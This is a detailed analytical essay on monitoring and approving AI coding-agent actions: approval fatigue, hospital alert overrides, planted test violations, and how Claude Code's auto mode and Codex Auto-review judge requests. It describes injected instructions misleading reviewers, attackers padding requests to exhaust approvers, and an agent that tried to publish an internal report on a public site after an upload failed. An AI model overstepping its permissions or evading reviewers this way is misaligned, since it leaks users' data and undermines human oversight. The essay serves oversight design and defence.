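Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In March 2026, its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93%. Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted in either case, so the difference may not mean that users became less careful.

Neither figure shows by itself that users don't read. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests break a rule, and three people answer all of them:

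| Approver | Requests refused | Approval rate | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every request correctly | 10 | 99% | 10 |
| Refuses 30 requests at random | 30 | 97% | 0.3 on average |
| Allows everything | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The perfect approver has a higher approval rate than the one who refuses at random. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to know how each treats harmless and rule-breaking requests separately. A simple measure is the difference between the two approval rates:

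gap = share of harmless requests approved − share of rule-breaking requests approved.

A perfect approver has a gap of 100 percentage points. Someone who allows everything, refuses everything or answers at random has an expected gap of zero. In Hossain and colleagues' test, the gap was about 37 points with the conventional screen and 62 with the Cumulative Consent Ledger.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Code allow a rough comparison of approval rates for harmless and dangerous prompts. If nearly all real prompts are harmless, users approve about 97% of harmless prompts, while testers approved 86% of the dangerous ones. The gap is about 11 points, but only about two for testers who had already answered 50 prompts. The comparison is crude because the users and testers were different people doing different work, but the small gap is much more direct evidence of weak review than the 97% approval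 rate alone.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Many of these rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since users have their own ideas about how to do a task. Still, they are willing to say no when a question seems worth their time. That is a reason to raise a foreseeable exception in the plan, where "I will send the auditor one total per supplier" may get more thought than in the thirtieth prompt of the afternoon.

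### Reports of damaged files

Some people switch off review altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, most of them from GitHub's issue pages. In 80 of them, automatic approval contributed to the problem, for example because the user had turned on a mode that runs every action without asking. The paper attributes this to workload, since users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Approval requests were uninformative in 31 reports, some of which also involved automatic approval. In total, failures of user review contributed to the problem in 105 reports.

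Weak guardrails in the agents' software played a part in 218 reports and mistakes by the model in 168, so review was one weakness among several. The reports can't show how often review fails, because nobody files a complaint when an approver stops a bad deletion, and people who approve everything automatically probably let their agents do more. In 83 of the reports, the flaw had not been shown to cause harm.

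Like Anthropic's study, this research concerns requests about single commands. Among the reports with actual damage or a working attack, 44% involved overwritten files and 39% deleted ones. Both can be disastrous whatever the agent did earlier. The other 17% involved leaked secrets, which are closer to the invoice case, but the researchers didn't examine whether a person would have recognised a leak from its history.

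### Drug-interaction alerts

Hospitals have years of experience with warnings that depend on history. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software checks it against the patient's existing prescriptions and displays an alert if the combination is risky. Each drug may be safe alone, just as the agent may read the invoices and the auditor is a permitted recipient. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, and overriding it is like approving an action that a monitor has flagged.

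Doctors override most drug-drug interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies between 55.4% and 95.7%. The share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so no single figure describes how often doctors ignore a warning they should have heeded. Only five of the studies looked at patient outcomes.

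*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where clinicians overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts from 2009 to 2011. The researchers took the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and sampled eight overrides from each. They judged 338 of the 496 overrides (68%) appropriate, so even the clinicians who overrode most often usually had a good reason. The other 158 overrides exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

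Hospital researchers haven't solved the medical version of the 97% problem either. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure alert fatigue, using the number of alerts as a proxy. Only three reported how many overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues suggest that if fatigue caused the overrides, clinicians would override every kind of alert at a similar rate. When the rates differ, clinicians may be misjudging one kind of alert, or that kind may be poorly designed.

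Data from Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore allow a rough check. In January 2014 the hospital stopped displaying interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before with the five months after. These figures are for orders that triggered a single alert:

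| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction alerts | 19,217 | 4,461 |
| Orders cancelled after an interaction alert | 398 (2.1%) | 175 (3.9%) |
| Orders cancelled after an allergy alert | 21.4% | 17.9% |
| Orders cancelled after a duplicate-drug alert | 7.7% | 7.7% |

The hospital removed more than three-quarters of the interaction alerts, but doctors still overrode 96% of the rest, all of which concerned severe interactions. They didn't pay more attention to other kinds of alert either. The share of interaction alerts they heeded rose slightly, from 2.1% to 3.9%, but even this may not reflect a change in behavior. The earlier data don't separate severe from intermediate alerts, so doctors may have heeded 3.9% of the severe ones all along.

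Before the change, doctors cancelled orders ten times as often after an allergy alert as after an interaction alert. By Ray and colleagues' reasoning, this looks more like a belief that interaction alerts were rarely useful than like general alert fatigue. The screen offered little evidence against that belief, since it showed only the categories of the two drugs. Doctors had to click "Details" to see which drugs were involved and how serious the interaction was.

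This suggests that designers of monitors should not rely only on reducing the number of requests. Better tracking can cut the number sharply, but users who have learned that requests are uninformative may keep ignoring those that remain. The comparison with medicine is limited because a doctor who overrides an alert can watch the patient and change the prescription later, whereas the user can't take back an email. Hospital software also doesn't face an attacker trying to get a dangerous order through.

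### The price of one catch

Even attentive approvers are expensive when violations are rare. Let p be the share of requests that break a rule, c the share of those that approvers refuse, w the share of harmless requests they wrongly refuse, and t the time per request. To catch one violation, they have to spend on average:

requests = 1 / (p × c)

reading time = t / (p × c)

wrong refusals = w × (1 − p) / (p × c)

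For the Ledger, which had the lowest unsafe approval rate of Hossain and colleagues' four screens, c is 75.8%, w is 14.2% and t is 33.2 seconds (the median). If one request in 1,000 breaks a rule, one catch takes 1 / (0.001 × 0.758) ≈ 1,320 requests. The other rows of this table use the same rates:

| Requests that break a rule | Requests per catch | Reading time per catch | Wrong refusals per catch |
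|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (as in the test) | 2.6 | 1.5 minutes | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10 | 13 | 7 minutes | 1.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 132 | 73 minutes | 19 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,320 | 12 hours | 187 |

Someone who answers 30 requests a day would catch one violation about every six weeks and wrongly refuse about four harmless actions a day. The reading time estimate is probably too low because it uses the median as the average, which ignores the few requests that take much longer.

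For every ten violations caught, participants missed about 12 with the conventional screen and about three with the Ledger. But the Ledger didn't reduce the time or the number of wrong refusals per catch, because participants answered faster and wrongly refused fewer harmless requests with the conventional screen. At one violation per 1,000 requests, each catch with the conventional screen would take about 2,220 requests and ten hours, and come with about 185 wrong refusals.

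Since p has such a large effect, the best way to reduce the review time and wrong refusals per violation caught is to send people fewer harmless requests. Suppose one action in 1,000 breaks a rule, and the monitor asks for approval only when it detects a violation. With the error rates from Hossain and colleagues' scripted test, about one request in 48 would be a real violation. If approvers were as accurate as before, they would review about 63 requests, spend about 35 minutes and wrongly refuse about nine requests for each violation they caught.

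That saving lets more violations through. The monitor in the scripted test detected 89.2% of violations, and approvers would catch 75.8% of those, so together they would stop about 68%. The calculation also assumes that people judge flagged actions as well as they judged the mixture of actions in the study. They might do worse, because a harmless action that the monitor flagged by mistake may also look suspicious to a person.

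### Why real approvers may do worse

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and American airport screeners show the same effect, and that researchers have found it hard to reduce.

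Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare, and want further studies that vary the share of violations. Nobody appears to have measured how large the effect would be for approval requests. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, reducing the share of targets from 50% to 1% multiplied the odds of a miss by about 5.7. If the same happened with the Ledger, approvers would miss about 64% of violations instead of 24%. At one violation per 1,000 requests, they would then catch one violation in about every 2,800 requests. That violation rate is also lower than the 1% in the experiment. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that real targets are well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks too.

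Reading a request differs from searching a picture, so the size of the effect could be quite different. An approver who expects every request to be harmless would probably also refuse fewer harmless ones. In that case, the estimates of 187 wrong refusals and of the number of catches would both be too high.

The volunteers in the laboratory gained nothing by approving a request, but the user wants the invoices finished and so has a reason to approve it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend that whoever reviews an action should not benefit from its approval. A bank's payments department can easily arrange this, but it is hardly possible for someone using an agent at home. They also argue that long use of AI agents erodes the skills that review requires. A user who hasn't reconciled invoices for a year may no longer notice an obviously wrong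 total.

An attacker could exploit fatigue. If people refuse less often after many approval requests, an injected instruction could lead the agent to make dozens of harmless requests before the harmful one. A monitor can count approval requests, as it counts transfers, and stop the session when the number is unusually high for the task.

Real approvers also have some advantages over test participants. They know the task, their own money or data may be at stake, and they can ask a colleague. Whether these outweigh the disadvantages probably varies by workplace, so each organisation has to test its own approvers.

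### Planting violations

Real requests alone won't reveal how many violations approvers miss. If one request in 1,000 were a violation, then at the Ledger's error rates only about one approval in 3,500 would be a missed violation. A second reviewer could check approvals for months without finding any.

Airports face the same difficulty with baggage screeners. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that add pre-recorded images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags, to improve detection and identify screeners who miss too much. Many countries require these systems. For AI agents, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that banks periodically insert a proposed action that is wrong but harmless, and intercept it before it runs. Mitchell and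 colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in the agent's output.

For a history-dependent rule, the planted request needs a false history as well. Anthropic could test people by changing one command, but a bad email to the auditor may differ from a good one only in how the agent made the attachment. The tester should therefore prepare pairs of requests with the same tool, file name and recipient. In one, the agent adds the invoices up into 12 totals, while in the other it copies 214 rows. An approver who allows both, or refuses both, isn't using the history. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor on 24 matched pairs of attacks and harmless tasks, and the same method would work for people.

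The monitor must block the planted action whatever the approver answers. It must also keep that action out of its real records, so that a fictitious transfer doesn't count towards the $5,000 cap and an approval doesn't create a standing exception. If the approver is the agent's own user, they would recognise an invented task as a test. The system would instead have to alter a real request, reveal the test as soon as the user has answered, and then show the true request.

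Planted violations also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that some projected weapons look artificial, which could make the system less effective. A planted email to an address that no one at the company has ever used would look artificial too. The tester should also vary the violations, because if they all involved invoices, approvers might learn to check only invoices.

Frequent planted violations change the behavior they are meant to measure. If one in 1,000 real requests is a violation and a tester adds one planted violation for every 50 real requests, the approver sees about 20 planted violations for each real one. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes how test items can change how common a rare event seems to labelers while its true frequency stays the same. This may be useful if it keeps approvers alert, but the measured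 catch rate then applies only while the planting continues.

The extra alertness from catching a mistake may not last long, though the evidence comes from a small sample. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, some participants saw the agent visibly fail at one task and later got a task with a hidden defect. When the defect came in the very next task, 12 of 24 participants fixed it. When a correct task came in between, only one of 11 did. Planted requests should therefore come at irregular intervals, with enough ordinary requests between them for attention to return to its usual level.

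A few planted tests give only a rough estimate of how well an individual approver catches bad actions. If someone catches 15 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 51% to 91%. With 75 out of 100, it runs from about 65% to 83%. An organisation can combine results from many approvers to compare two approval screens or two teams, but it shouldn't rank individuals on a handful of tests.

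### Measures to read together

Planted violations and their harmless twins together give the gap between the two approval rates. Other signs come from ordinary work, and each has an innocent explanation too:

| Measure | Sign of rubber-stamping | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals of planted violations | Many, or a growing share | The plants are too subtle |
| Approvals of their harmless twins | Nearly all, while the approver also allows most violations | None, if both rates are similar |
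| Decision time | It falls while the approval rate stays the same, or is no longer for complex requests | The approver has learned the task |
| Use of the evidence | The approver stops opening files, even when the stakes are high | The summary was enough |
| Edits and refusals | The approver almost never makes any | The agent has improved |
| Second review of past decisions | The second reviewer often disagrees | The rule is open to interpretation |

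Decision time is the easiest measure to collect and to misread. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants who detected a hidden defect tended to spend longer on the task. But participants who used the Ledger decided faster than those who read the full log, and approved somewhat fewer violations. A fixed minimum time would therefore penalise reviewers who decide quickly because their screen is good. It makes more sense to compare each person's decision times with their own earlier times on the same screen for similar requests. An answer after one second is still a bad sign if the request takes 20 seconds to read.

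The second reviewer should see the full record but not the first person's answer. Refusals are a good place to start, because at the Ledger's rates people refuse about 14% of harmless requests, so even a small sample would show what they refuse by mistake. A random sample of approvals would contain almost no violations, so the reviewer can instead look at unusually quick approvals, or concentrate on the people who approve the most, as the Harvard study did with overrides. Such a sample finds problems efficiently, but its error rate doesn't apply to approvals in general.

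To detect fatigue, Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes, though they haven't yet tested this measure. An organisation could plant requests during an approver's first month and compare later results with that baseline. It should also compare the start and end of long sessions, where Anthropic's testers differed most.

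Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all of this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance. A measure also tends to lose its value once people have a reason to aim for it (Goodhart's law). If a company rewards approvers for catching planted test requests, they may learn to spot those instead of real violations. Approvers should at least know that tests take place and who sees the results, even if they don't know which requests are tests.

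### When approvers fail

An approver who misses several planted violations may need a break, a different task or more training, all of which Mitchell and colleagues suggest. If most approvers miss them, the cause is more likely to be the screen or the number of requests. The tester can test this by giving some approvers a different screen and planting the same violations.

Hsu and colleagues also propose that banks describe an agent using five levels of autonomy. At one level, a person approves every important action. At the next, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. A bank can claim the stricter level only if its records show that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If reviewers approve by reflex, the agent belongs at the more autonomous level, even if its settings require approval for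 every important action.

For the invoice task, that means planning as if the user would approve the bad email. A company that can't accept the consequence should have the monitor refuse any attachment with individual rows, and let the user send such a file personally when the auditor needs it.

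## Letting an automated reviewer decide first

If the user is likely to approve the bad email, a second model could check the request first. This reviewer doesn't get tired, and it can answer while the user sleeps. But it can only judge a sequence of actions if it receives the relevant history, and the two best-known products give it different information.

### What auto mode's classifier reads

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode first applies any rules from users and administrators, then allows most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder. Its classifier reviews nearly everything else, such as shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services like email. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to outside addresses, mass-deleting cloud storage and changing live systems.

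The review has two stages. In the first, the classifier answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it answers. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user instead. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action.

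The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except for lookups such as opening or searching files. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't argue for its action, and tool results so that text planted in a file can't reach the classifier directly. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on real cases where an agent had overstepped. When given only tool calls, it missed the fewest of these cases but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

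The classifier can therefore judge a sequence if the decisive fact is in a command, but often not if it is in a command's result. Some of its default rules depend on history. For example, the agent may delete jobs it created earlier in the session, but not a database that was already there unless the user named it. The record of tool calls is enough to apply that rule. But if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for protection against injected text.

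In the invoice case, the classifier receives the words "summary totals only". If it also receives a command that explicitly selects the 214 rows, it can recognise the violation. If the agent instead ran an existing script called make_report, the classifier receives little more than the script's name. In Alex's email example, the classifier could see the sales figures in the draft reply to Marco, but not that they came from a message Marco never received.

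The user's restriction can also disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the restriction no longer applies if the message with "summary totals only" has been dropped. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

A developer can restore some of the missing history. Claude Code lets a program attach a note to a tool's result, and the classifier reads the note. A monitor could use the note to record that report.csv came from the invoice table, as long as the note contains only recorded facts and no text from the file. These details apply to checks that Claude Code requests itself, but in many sessions Anthropic's servers now run the check as part of the agent's own model requests.

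### Codex reviews requests to leave the sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, where it can edit certain files and run commands without approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a second agent that reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox, for example to contact a website. In an illustrative snapshot of use at OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review, and the reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

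This reviewer gets more of the history than auto mode's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it receives a compact transcript that typically includes relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible messages. It can also look things up itself, though it rarely does. For the invoice email, the two designs compare as follows:

| Part of the history | Auto mode's classifier | Codex's reviewer |
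|---|---|---|
| "Summary totals only" | Yes, while the message remains in the conversation | Yes, if the transcript keeps it |
| The command that copied the rows | Yes | Yes, if the transcript keeps it |
| The invoices and the vendor's note | No | Possibly, as tool outputs |
| The agent's explanation | No | Visible messages, but not hidden reasoning |

Codex's reviewer can therefore recognise raw invoice rows more easily, but it could also see a false description of report.csv in the vendor's note. Trębacz and colleagues found in their own attack tests that the reviewer could sometimes be misled into approving commands. In synthetic tests, it denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped and 99.3% of injected attacks of three kinds.

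Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test both products on 72 injection scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is weak evidence about which reviewer is better, because the agents were not equally vulnerable to begin with. Without a reviewer, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore cut successful attacks by about 70%, while auto mode had almost none to stop. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

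OpenAI's Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one exact action for one retry. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which can refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### What auto mode's results show

In the study of planted commands described in the previous section, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its rate didn't fall in longer sessions. Anthropic also counted the commands on which the classifier and the testers disagreed, from which the full breakdown follows:

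| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Sending the 116 commands that the classifier allowed to the same testers would have stopped only six more. This is strong evidence that the classifier catches plainly dangerous commands that inattentive people miss, but not that it would catch violations that depend on earlier steps. The comparison gives no false-alarm rate because it leaves out harmless commands.

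An earlier test by Anthropic, published in March 2026, covers both kinds of error:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overstepping missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In some, it treated approval of a similar action earlier in the session as consent. This is a serious weakness for history-dependent rules, because it can turn a one-time exception into a standing one that nobody granted. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably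 a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

Results from real use are harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, judging how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

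These are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on how many harmless sessions were flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of which contained serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all six. If they flagged 95 sessions in total in manual mode and 250 in auto mode, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. The result is consistent with auto mode preventing harm but doesn't establish that it does.

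The best evidence on the effect of context comes from *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. In a pilot, Apollo inserted failures and attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, including whether a code repository was public, whether it held unsaved work and how to treat different kinds of data. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes attacks Anthropic had studied while making the changes, but the classifier also improved on a set Anthropic never had access to, where it caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught.

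Extra facts about an action's surroundings can improve a reviewer's judgement. The 7% miss rate comes from synthetic attacks built to find weaknesses, so it doesn't measure how often the reviewer misses harmful actions in ordinary use. Anthropic gives no matching figure for harmless actions blocked.

Apollo Research also asks when a reviewer should step in. In the invoice task, the reviewer could block the agent from copying the rows or wait until it tries to send the email. Copying is often harmless, so blocking it would interrupt legitimate work, but waiting leaves only one chance to stop the leak.

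### Automatic review without the user's knowledge

A user can turn off auto mode in Claude Code, and Auto-review in Codex is an explicit setting. In the Claude chatbot, users can set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", but Michael and Roesner found that the chatbot created an email draft without asking when "Needs approval" was selected. A log in the browser marked the call as needing no approval. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

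They concluded that a model was sometimes answering in the user's place, although they couldn't inspect the software. Users weren't notified and could prevent this only by cutting off the tool. An unwanted draft does little damage, but someone who relies on "Needs approval" to stop a leak would wrongly believe that every call was waiting for their answer. A system should therefore tell users when a model may answer for them and let them require a person's answer instead. Its approval record should also state whether the user or a model answered, because an auditor can't otherwise tell a user's exception from a model's guess.

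### Detailed accounts can cause false alarms

A reviewer can also be too strict. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five models as overseers of another AI's restaurant recommendations. Each of the 19 tasks had a correct version and one that broke a single requirement, such as a budget. The overseer always received the customer reviews that exposed the mistake. The researchers varied only the AI's account of how it had checked its answer (the trace) and whether each review was labelled with the restaurant it described.

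Without those labels, the overseers wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations when there was no trace and 60% when the trace was detailed. They caught 99% to 100% of the mistakes either way, so the detailed trace made them more likely to reject recommendations but no better at finding errors. In about 60% of the wrong rejections, the overseer's stated reason was that it couldn't match a review to a restaurant. Adding the labels eliminated that reason and cut the odds of a wrong rejection by about two-thirds. Wrong rejections still rose with longer traces in three of the models, but barely changed in the other two, both versions of Claude Opus.

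These traces were the AI's claims about its work, so the result isn't evidence against giving a reviewer a monitor's record of events. It supports leaving out the agent's own account, as auto mode does, and stating which file or step each piece of evidence belongs to. The support is indirect because the study used restaurant recommendations rather than agent actions. The study also couldn't test whether a trace can hide a violation, because the proof was always visible.

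Chen and colleagues also found that an automated reviewer's self-reported confidence may be a poor guide to which cases need human review. The model with the most false alarms had an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected an answer and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

### Three arrangements for a history-dependent rule

A designer can place a model between the monitor and the human approver, or use it instead of both. The table below estimates the results for 100,000 actions, of which 100 break a rule. The monitor and the approver have the same error rates as in the previous section. In the middle row, the model is assumed to pass on to the approver 80% of the real violations it receives and 10% of the false alarms, and to clear the rest. In the last row, it is assumed to block 0.4% of harmless actions, as in Anthropic's test on coding work.

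| Arrangement | Violations let through | Harmless actions refused | Requests to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, then person | 32 | 590 | 4,250 |
| Fixed rule, then model, then person | 46 | 60 | 490 |
| Model alone | 20 to 80 | 400 | 0 |

When a fixed rule flags actions and a person reviews them, the violations that get through are those the monitor misses (11) and those the person approves (about 22).

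Adding the model cuts the requests sent to the person by almost 90%, but the model also clears 18 violations that the person would otherwise have seen. Both effects come from letting the model clear alerts. If a rule protects bank details, a designer could let the model only refuse requests or pass them to the person. The time saved may be worth an occasional wrong clearance when the rule is about an internal report. The person might also do better than the table assumes, because about one request in seven would now be a real violation, compared with one in 48 before.

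The last row varies so much because the result depends on what the model receives. If the model has the decisive facts and catches 80% of violations, it does better than the other two arrangements, since no later stage can release what it blocks. If it lacks the history, it may do no better than Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which found 20% of the cumulative violations when run without its accumulated state. A model deciding alone also may not apply a rule the same way twice, and it has no authority to make an exception.

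One product can mix the arrangements. In Claude Code, a hook (a program that runs before a tool call) can force a prompt even in auto mode. A developer could run the history-dependent monitor as a hook, so that its alerts go straight to the user while the classifier handles other risks.

### What the model should pass on

When the model sends a request to a person, it should keep the monitor's evidence and add to it. In most sessions, Anthropic gives only a rule name, such as "Data Exfiltration", as the reason for a block. That may be enough for an agent looking for another route, but a user can't tell from it which data would leave or where that data came from.

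The most useful thing the model can add to an approval request is a question the approver can answer about the point it couldn't settle, such as "Does one total per supplier count as a summary?" The request should also list what the model didn't receive, such as the contents of report.csv. A recommendation or confidence score is less useful because the model may be wrong even when its confidence is high, and a tired approver may simply follow it.

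The person also needs to know about earlier refusals. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, which auto mode blocked. If an agent makes three such attempts and the user sees only the last, that attempt may look isolated. The monitor should record blocked attempts in the history and list them in the approval request: "The agent has already tried to send this file twice, to two other addresses."
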